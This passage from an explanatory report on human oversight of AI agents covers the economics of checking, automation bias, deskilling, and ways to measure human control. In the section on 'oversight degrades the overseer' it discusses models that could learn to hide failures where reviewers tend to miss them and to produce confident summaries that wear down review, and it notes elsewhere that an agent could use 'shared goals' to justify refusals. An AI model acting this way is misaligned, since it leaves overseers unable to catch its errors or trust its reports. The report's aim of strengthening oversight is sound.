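- Prioritisation: it puts the team's shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it is working with.

The difference between a responsive agent and one with a better display is easiest to see when something goes wrong. A transparent email agent might list a customer's complaint about an injury in its daily summary, with a correct confidence score. A responsive agent would also detect that the worker had not opened the summary, and would raise the complaint again before replying to the customer.

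Chiou and Lee are right that a well-timed response can matter more than another number on the screen, but people still need information when an agent meets their criteria. An agent that anticipates someone's needs can guess wrong, and the person has to be able to see when it does. Prioritisation also reopens the question of whose reasons count, since an agent could use "shared goals" to justify almost any refusal unless it reports the conflict and identifies who can settle it.

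The measure was unfinished. The researchers had listed 15 known problems in human-machine work, grouped them into the five criteria, and searched for studies that supported or contradicted them. They found support for each, but had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring scheme or validated it with human participants. SERC's *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (2025), slides from a US systems-engineering research centre, addresses responsivity and also concerns validating an instrument. Until such work shows that higher scores are associated with better decisions about when to rely on an AI, the criteria are more useful as a checklist for designers than as a test for systems.

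## Why well-founded trust can still weaken oversight

Even if a worker's trust in an agent matches its reliability perfectly, the worker will check it less as it improves. This is usually the right decision, because checking takes time and finds fewer and fewer errors. Eventually no human corrects the agent, even though nobody has misjudged its reliability.

### When checking stops paying

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

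$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check catches the error, $L$ is the loss an uncaught error causes, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

In an invented example, an agent pays a company's suppliers. Each wrong payment costs the company £10,000. A check costs £2 of someone's time and catches half of the errors, so checking saves more than it costs if the error rate is above 0.04%. The table compares two agents over 100,000 payments, one with an error rate above 0.04% and one below.

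| | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from each £2 check | £5 | £1 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |
| Wrong payments | 100 | 20 |
| Errors a person catches | 50 | 0 |
| Errors nobody catches | 50 | 20 |
| Losses plus checking costs | £700,000 | £200,000 |

The second agent is much better for the company. Having people check its payments would cost £200,000 and prevent £100,000 of losses. But the number of errors that people correct has fallen from 50 to none.

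Some reductions in the error rate let more errors through. At an error rate of 0.05%, checking saves more than it costs, and 25 of the 50 errors escape. At 0.03%, checking is no longer worth the money, so all 30 errors escape. The total cost still falls, from £450,000 to £300,000, but that doesn't help people outside the company who are harmed by the errors. A growing workload can have the same effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that each review can become more accurate while the whole system becomes more dangerous. In its example, a review agency's applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

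People can also check more or less thoroughly. Suppose that $t$ minutes of checking leave a share $e^{-kt}$ of the errors undetected, and that each minute costs $w$. The total cost per action is

$$pLe^{-kt} + wt,$$

which is lowest when $pe^{-kt} = w/(kL)$. The left side is the rate at which errors escape, and the right side does not depend on $p$. So a better agent saves the worker time without improving the finished work, until $p$ falls to $w/(kL)$ and checking stops altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts the same pattern, although it tested its prediction about checking time on AI reviewers, not people.

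In that paper's model, a worker who underestimates the agent's error rate by a factor of $m$ incurs an extra loss proportional to $m - 1 - \ln m$. The loss is 6.7 units if the worker believes the agent is ten times better than it is, but only 1.4 if the worker believes it is ten times worse ($m = 0.1$), so it is safer to err on the side of distrust.

The worker also needs evidence that the error rate is low enough to stop checking, and this evidence comes from checking. If checking catches half of the errors, the company would need about 15,000 checks in a row without finding one to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.04%. A vendor's update could make that evidence obsolete. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that as agents improve, the purpose of checking shifts from catching frequent errors to keeping trust calibrated, a benefit the simple rule leaves out.

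### Is this a loss of control?

The tracking and tracing conditions do not require anyone to inspect each payment. If a finance manager knows that about 20 payments in 100,000 will be wrong, accepts this for good reasons and answers for the result, the manager has exercised prior control. If people then stop correcting payments, that alone is not a loss of meaningful human control.

Well-founded trust can weaken oversight when the manager stops receiving information about the agent's errors. The 0.02% error rate covers the kinds of error the company has already measured. If the company drops a supplier and the agent is not told, every later payment to that supplier is wrong, and last month's error rate does not predict this. Checking a random 1% of payments would cost £2,000 per 100,000 payments and would probably reveal the problem fairly soon if the supplier received many payments. Without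 such a sample, the manager is still formally responsible but cannot learn that the reasons for trusting the agent have changed.

The answer also depends on whether the rule takes into account how much each error would lose. Suppose an error in 99% of the payments would lose £1,000, while an error in the other 1% would lose £901,000. The average is still £10,000, so a rule based on the average would require no checks. But at an error rate of 0.02%, checking is worthwhile for any payment where an error would lose more than £20,000. If people checked only the 1,000 large payments, they would still be correcting errors where it matters most. The checks would cost £2,000 and cut the expected loss by about £90,000, nearly half of the total.

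Even this rule works only if someone can put a price on the loss. That is reasonable for a supplier's invoice, but much harder when a triage assistant ranks a dying patient last. The reviewer must also keep catching half of the errors. That is difficult because people are bad at looking carefully for something that is almost never there, and an average batch of 1,000 large payments has an 82% chance of containing no errors.

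### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator's contribution may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced, but automation removes the practice and knowledge that contribution requires.

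Monitoring is hard in itself. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must do this kind of monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

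Taking over is also hard. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system lacks this situation awareness. They may also be out of practice just when a fault demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills its operators had learned through manual work, and that later operators would not have those skills.

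The National Academies committee calls the result a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance when it works but can make failures worse because people have come to depend on it. The committee also notes that automation exists partly to free people for other tasks, so a person who uses it as intended will often be paying attention to something else.

Poor vigilance also affects when checking is worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the catch rate in the payments example fell from one half to one tenth, a £2 check on the less reliable agent would save only £1, so the company would have reason to stop checking that agent too. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI becomes more accurate.

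### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists rated the images correctly:

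| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so these figures show that radiologists are susceptible to the bias but not how often it leads them to make errors in clinical practice.

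A missing warning can mislead people as well. Sánchez also reviews a study of ten British breast-screening readers in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Training does not fully prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

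### Do skills really decay?

The evidence on skill decay is more mixed. In a study Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

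In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

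The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate while they had access to it, so they may never have depended on it. The margin of error also includes a fall of about five percentage points in that group.

People who start with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that the assisted group averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need to oversee AI-written code. The assisted group did not complete the task significantly faster.

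How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it for explanations or worked to understand its code averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who mostly handed over the work averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, so part of the gap may reflect existing differences between them.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it, though the unaided students had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks. Other trials have found benefits. In a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27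 standard deviations. Most of the gain went to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

Experienced programmers worry about losing their grasp of their own projects. Of the 21 users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about this and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns, arguing that reliable oversight requires attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that extended use of AI weakens all four. They add that current agents worsen the problem by giving people long records to follow and repeated requests to approve. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", so developers should give the overseer's mental needs as much importance as the agent's capabilities.

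They also propose that the damage could feed on itself:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds confident.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training.
3. The model learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These give the next overseer less reason to think, and careless approvals become more common.

Oversight can weaken without anyone intending it. Suppose that tired reviewers approve 95% of short, confidently worded plans but only 80% of equally good plans that list uncertainties. Training that rewards approval will then favour the confidently worded plans. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that a model could learn which failures people tend to miss, and conceal problems where people are likely to overlook them.

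The paper presents no new experiment. Its claims about vigilance and situation awareness rest on decades of research, but its claims about how AI affects people's skills rely partly on small or recent studies. Much of this evidence concerns people doing their own work with an AI's help. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments all day may be affected differently, and may never have had the relevant skill.

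The training loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Parts of it have support. Developers train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they cite no study in which careless approvals made a later agent harder to oversee. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, then comparing how many errors new reviewers catch in each copy's work.

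Developers could also weaken the loop by training models on outcomes they have checked, such as whether the right supplier received the money. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective, but it should also reduce the harm from careless human approvals.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but some adaptation occurs. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of its coding agent approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent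 more often.

### Remedies for the overseer

**Deliberate friction** makes people think before they approve something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an overseer to decide before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind an important approval. Friction makes a check take more effort, so under the checking rule it is worthwhile only if it also makes the check better. Adding friction to every request would probably increase approval fatigue.

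Selective warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors trained to use AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half of the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other AI models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two parts helped. The traffic light is also itself an automated check that directs a person's attention.

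People also put more effort into checking when it takes less work or when the consequences of an error are more obvious, according to research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The paper argues that telling them to be careful "treats attention as a personality trait". For the payments agent, showing the invoice next to the proposed payment would probably help more than another reminder to check.

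**Unaided practice** is meant to maintain skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The National Academies committee cites evidence that periods of manual work can improve engagement and help people retain skills. In an office, a worker could handle complaints without the email agent one morning a week. But routine cases won't prepare anyone for rare ones, so practice should include unusual cases and, because nobody can rehearse every fault, general ways of working out what has gone wrong.

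Feedback on how people use AI may help too. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on learning fraction arithmetic with 704 people, most of whom had an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some saw messages between exercises about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. The messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and improved results on a later test without AI. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect. Learning fractions is very different from overseeing an agent, but the result suggests that people can change their habits without losing access to the AI.

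**Rotation** moves people to other work before their attention fades. The half-hour limit on vigilance is a strong reason to rotate, but situation awareness also takes time to build. If a new overseer needs 15 minutes to understand what an agent has been doing, changing people every 30 minutes would use up half of each turn on catching up. Rotation therefore works better for separate decisions, such as checking payments, than for following one long task. Overlapping shifts would reduce the problem but require more staff.

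**Separating the overseer from the beneficiary** addresses the reviewer's motives instead of their attention. The checking rule assumes that the reviewer cares about the whole loss. If a wrong payment loses the company £10,000 but is only as bad for the reviewer as losing £100, the reviewer has no personal reason to check until the error rate exceeds 4%, a hundred times the threshold that suits the company. A target for payments processed per hour would make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers who do not gain from approval and whose employers reward careful work. But an independent reviewer may know less about the suppliers, so they need easy access to someone who knows more.

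There is little direct evidence for any of these remedies from people who oversee AI agents over months. Practice and independent review still seem worth adopting where errors would do serious harm, because the reasons for them hold even if the training loop does not exist.

### Should automated checks replace human review?

Another response is to stop giving people tasks they do badly. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports this view from computer security, where companies expect to run thousands of agents. Boredom doesn't affect automated checks, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers refused.

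Automated checks are also cost-effective. Suppose a check costs one penny per payment and catches 90% of the errors. Even at an error rate of 0.02%, it saves £1.80 per payment on average, so the company should run it on every payment. That would leave only two of the 20 errors that nobody was catching.

Some evidence from medicine supports reducing human review. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% compared with the usual reading by two people. It also raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, without an increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. But radiologists still made the final decisions, so the trial supports reducing human reading but not removing it.

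Human reviewers can also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%, about the same as doctors without it. The trial used only 50 doctors and six written cases, but it shows that adding a person to a more accurate system does not always improve the result.

The main danger is that the checker may share the agent's weaknesses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence because the two systems' errors are correlated. If 15 of the 20 wrong payments come from a flaw that both systems share, the check will miss all 15, however well it did in tests on other errors. Checks that use different evidence, such as a bank's record of who owns an account, reduce this risk more than a second check by a similar model.

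*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that automation also moves the work of verification rather than removing it, because someone still has to set the agent's authority beforehand, keep evidence while it runs, validate the result, and give people a way to dispute it. People are better suited to some of this work than to approving actions one at a time. For example, hospitals across the United States used a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez points out that doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have discovered this.

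Automated checks can also help people decide where to look. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers use test failures to choose which parts of an agent's work to examine.

The strongest case is therefore for automated checks on every action, with people reviewing the most serious actions and a random sample of the rest. But good automated checks also make human review harder to justify. In the payments example, they would cut the remaining error rate to 0.002%, so a manual check would be worth its cost only where an error would lose more than £200,000, up from £20,000. Reviewers would also see even fewer errors and get even less practice. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

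## Measuring whether the human is in control

An organisation that trains people to oversee an AI system needs to know whether they can control it. The simplest test is a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of possible items, such as whether the reviewer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. A reviewer who approves everything could still meet all three. The alternative is to observe people while they oversee the system and record whether they notice its errors, step in when necessary and overrule it correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and someone has to decide when overruling the system is correct.

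### Three components of control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to make such testing practical in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They propose measuring three components:

- **Subjective control** is the person's experience of being in control. Researchers use a questionnaire, then show the person some of the team's decisions again and ask how content they are with them.
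- **Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow an outside authority's rules, such as a hospital's guidelines. An expert judges which decisions comply, and researchers calculate the proportion that do.
- **Moral control** is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values, which matter most when the guidelines give no clear answer. Researchers ask about these values beforehand and check whether the decisions match them.

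Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is weak evidence of control, because a team can comply by coincidence. Testing the tracking condition would also require checking whether the team's decisions change when the relevant reasons change.

### The triage experiment

They tried out the measures in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would have to ration intensive care. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor in a simulated emergency unit. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant had to send each one to intensive care, to a ward, or home. Intensive care had only three beds and the ward six. Participants had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines and were told to use their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer.

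Everyone worked alone in the first round. They then completed three more rounds in random order, each with a different team design pattern:

- Advice: the agent showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a treatment, but the participant decided.
- Shared triage: the participant assigned some patients to the agent and handled the rest. The agent handed back patients whose priority was too similar for it to choose between them.
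- Delegated triage: the agent decided about every patient, using the guidelines and the values the participant had stated earlier.

Across all four rounds, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Full compliance was impossible because there were too few beds to give every patient the prescribed care. Compliance was highest with shared triage, followed by advice and then delegated triage, which was not significantly better than participants working alone.

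Participants' ratings of their own control and of their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between rounds, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. They reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone, and found that arrangement less believable and less enjoyable. So they noticed a difference, but their answers about control did not reflect it. One question was whether "my decisions" had distributed care well. The researchers point out that participants could agree without having felt in control, or could answer while thinking only of the decisions they had made themselves.

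The measure of moral control showed no link between participants' values and their decisions. Before the three team rounds, participants said whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect their priority. Each decision scored +1 if it matched these values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated. The average was close to zero in every round, ranging from −0.22 to 0.12. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly attribute this to their method, because a few abstract questions may not lead people to think deeply about their values.

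The delegated round suggests another problem with the measure. The researchers had programmed the participant's stated values into the agent, yet its decisions still averaged −0.14 on the measure. Each of these four factors could raise or lower a patient's triage score by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the values could rarely change a decision. Since the measure did not detect values that the researchers had programmed in, it cannot show that participants lacked moral control.

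### What the experiment supports

The paper's abstract is more positive than these results. It describes the measures as sensitive enough to detect effects of team design on meaningful human control, and says that participants who received advice or shared the triage "were able to exercise more control". The researchers had designed those rounds to give participants more opportunity to decide, but participants did not report significantly more control. Of the three components, only normative control produced a clear difference. The conclusion acknowledges that the moral measure was not sensitive enough. It counts the subjective measures as sensitive based on differences in believability, engagement and moral load rather than in self-rated control.

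The normative result is also hard to interpret as a measure of control. Participants had the lowest compliance when they worked alone, even though they made every decision themselves. The measure therefore seems to reflect how good the decisions were more than who controlled them. Differences in practice and patients may also have affected the comparison, since the solo round always came first and each round used its own series of patients.

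A small sample makes it risky to conclude that team design has no effect on how much control people feel. With 21 people, a comparison of two rounds has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the individual differences, so smaller effects would often be missed. The results also cannot show how experienced doctors would respond.

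The standard for compliance came from one expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. The nurse judged 64 patient descriptions one at a time, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant might have had a good reason to break the standard, such as sending a severely ill but fit patient to a ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone worse off. Another expert might also have judged some cases differently. The experiment gives some evidence that team design affects compliance with this nurse's standard. To conclude more than that, researchers would need to use several experts who could see the whole situation, and report how often those experts agreed.

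### How much does the person contribute?

Compliance does not reveal how much the person affected the decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this "causal responsibility". If $Y$ is the AI's recommendation and $Z$ is the action that follows, the human's share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}, \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

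$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the action will be. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation determines the action, and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not help predict the action.

In an invented example, an email agent reviews 100 refund claims and recommends paying 50 and refusing 50. The table compares three workers who make the final decisions.

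| What the worker does | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid Y)$ | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every recommendation | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% |
| Reverses 5 recommendations of each kind | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Ignores the agent and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The first worker scores zero because the agent's recommendations fully predict the outcomes. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score, which shows that the measure captures influence rather than good judgement. A worker who reads every claim carefully and agrees with the agent each time would also score zero, so a low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove neglect.

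Douer and Meyer also use the measure to predict how much a person can contribute. They model a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has the final say. They assume the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the weapon is, and weighs the two kinds of mistake as its designers do. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The result is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only abort it. However, the model ignores time pressure, which could make these two arrangements very different in practice.

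Real people intervene more than this. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played a quality inspector who identified defective items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. An automated aid showed a red or green signal for each item. Half of the students had an easier version of the task, which made them more accurate, and every student worked with two aids, one more accurate than the other.

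| Student | Aid | Best share, according to the model | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the less accurate students had the more accurate aid, they contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Together, the students and the aid were worse at telling defective items from sound ones than the aid was alone. An organisation could therefore make its decisions worse by trying to increase how much its reviewers contribute to them.

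### Hits, misses and false alarms

Testers need to know the right answers to judge whether a person's interventions are any good. They can then use signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to human oversight. The "signal" is an error by the AI. A reviewer scores a hit by rejecting a wrong output, a miss by accepting one, and a false alarm by rejecting a sound output.

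The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 2% of an email agent's drafts are wrong, a worker who approves them all is right 98% of the time but catches none of the errors.

Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from sound ones, called sensitivity ($d'$), from how readily they reject things, called the criterion ($c$):

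$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. These three imaginary reviewers are equally sensitive:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
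| Neutral | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The lenient reviewer misses five times as many errors as the suspicious one but is no worse at distinguishing faulty drafts from sound ones. Telling this reviewer that misses do more harm than false alarms might be enough to correct the problem. A reviewer with a low $d'$ needs better information or more training, since rejecting more drafts would only replace misses with false alarms.

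A reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors it catches, doesn't show how often it rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the error was always available, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it, some models became more likely to reject it. One went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The study also checked whether the models had identified the broken requirement, which they had in 98% of hits. Tests of people should include the same check, because a reviewer can reject a bad draft for an irrelevant reason.

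### Planting known errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors reviewers have missed. Evaluators can count misses by planting errors among cases they have already verified. Anthropic did this when it put a dangerous command into its testers' permission requests.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains how to run such tests. One of its main recommendations is to test people both with and without their usual automated checker. In the paper's simulation, an organisation with an excellent checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but its staff had stopped practising and caught only 21.5% when it first failed. These figures come from a model, but they show how a test with the checker switched on could miss the problem.

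Testers should also score the checker alone. If the person and the checker use independent evidence, and the person combines it well, their sensitivities should add up as

$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{checker}}.$$

A person with a $d'$ of 1.65 and a checker with a $d'$ of 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this would raise the hit rate from 50% for the person alone to 91% for the team. A lower result suggests that the person defers to the checker too much, or that both rely on the same evidence. The team may also fall short if the checker gives only a pass or fail, because that leaves out how close each case was.

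Small tests give imprecise estimates. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the estimate of this person's $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.25. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. With 400 sound cases, the range narrows to about 38% to 62%.

If a worker reviews 200 drafts a day and testers plant two errors among them, testing the worker on 100 planted errors takes 50 working days. Planting 40 a day would be much faster, but with errors that common, the worker would probably check more carefully than usual. Ten workers could complete the slower test in a week, but the result would describe the group rather than any one worker. Software also has to keep any planted errors the worker approves from reaching customers.

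The test measures only the kinds of error that testers thought to plant. When someone misses a planted error, testers also need to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant information was available, whether the person noticed it, and how they interpreted it. If the delivery date was never on the screen, training the worker to look harder will not help.

### Measures for AI agents

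An agent's work is harder to score than a single recommendation, because an error may lie in an assumption made many steps earlier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. With a detailed display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so measuring only speed and confidence would have made the new interface look like a success.

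Another approach is to measure how much human review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a measure called READY, which calculates what share of the work people must review for the whole system to reach a chosen level of reliability. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. READY can help decide how many reviewers to employ, but it does not replace a test of whether those reviewers catch errors.

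These measures provide little evidence of whether anyone can answer for the outcome, as the tracing condition requires. In one chapter of his Delft thesis, Verhagen asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control over firefighting robots that leave moral decisions to humans. In the resulting method, people work with the robot in a simulation. Researchers measure traceability objectively, through people's situation awareness and performance, and subjectively, through their own answers. They then interview people about the reasons behind the outcomes.

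The interviews matter because the same outcome can involve very different degrees of control. In the triage experiment, interviews could have distinguished participants who broke a guideline to save a bed from those who had misunderstood it. But people may invent reasons afterwards, so researchers should compare participants' answers with a record of what they saw and did. Five experts are enough to develop a method, but validating it would take more.

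### A test battery

No single measure covers all of this, so a sound evaluation needs several. The table lists possible measures for the email agent.

| What to test | How to test it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Check whether the worker's screen shows the evidence for each planted error in time | Share of errors that a careful worker could have found |
| Detection | Plant errors among sound drafts at the normal workload, both early and late in a shift | Hits, false alarms, time taken and the reason for each rejection |
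| Intervention | Ask the worker, without warning, to stop, redirect and undo a task | Time until the command takes effect, and the damage done by then |
| Tracking | Change one relevant fact or instruction and run the same case again | Whether the agent's behaviour changes to match |
| Tracing | Choose some finished actions and interview the people responsible | Whether someone knew the agent's limits and can explain the decision |
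| Failures | Switch off the automated checker, then the agent's connection | Detection without the checker, and whether the fallback works |
| Contribution | Compare the agent's recommendations with the final actions | The worker's share, and whether their changes were improvements |
| Experience | Ask about control, trust and workload | Where people's impressions differ from the other results |

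The battery should also cover all six dimensions of control that Boardman and McNeish list. Freedom of choice is easy to overlook, since a worker may detect every error and still only be able to accept or reject the draft. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) includes self-control among the conditions for effective oversight, which is a good reason to test people when they are tired as well as fresh.

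Testers should not add the results into one score, because a high rating for felt control could then make up for a stop button that doesn't work. Setting a minimum standard for each test before seeing any results is safer. For detection, the standard could be catching 80% of planted errors that would cost more than £1,000, with no more than 10% false alarms.

Some qualities have no agreed standard. Langer, Lazar and Baum give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. For these qualities, testers can ask several experts to judge each decision in context, and treat disagreements among them separately from clear errors.

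The tests need repeating because an update to the AI or a change of staff can make old results unreliable, but how often to repeat them is also a matter of judgement. A reasonable compromise would be to run all the tests before the agent starts work and after each major update, and to plant a few errors every week in between.

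## What laws and policies require

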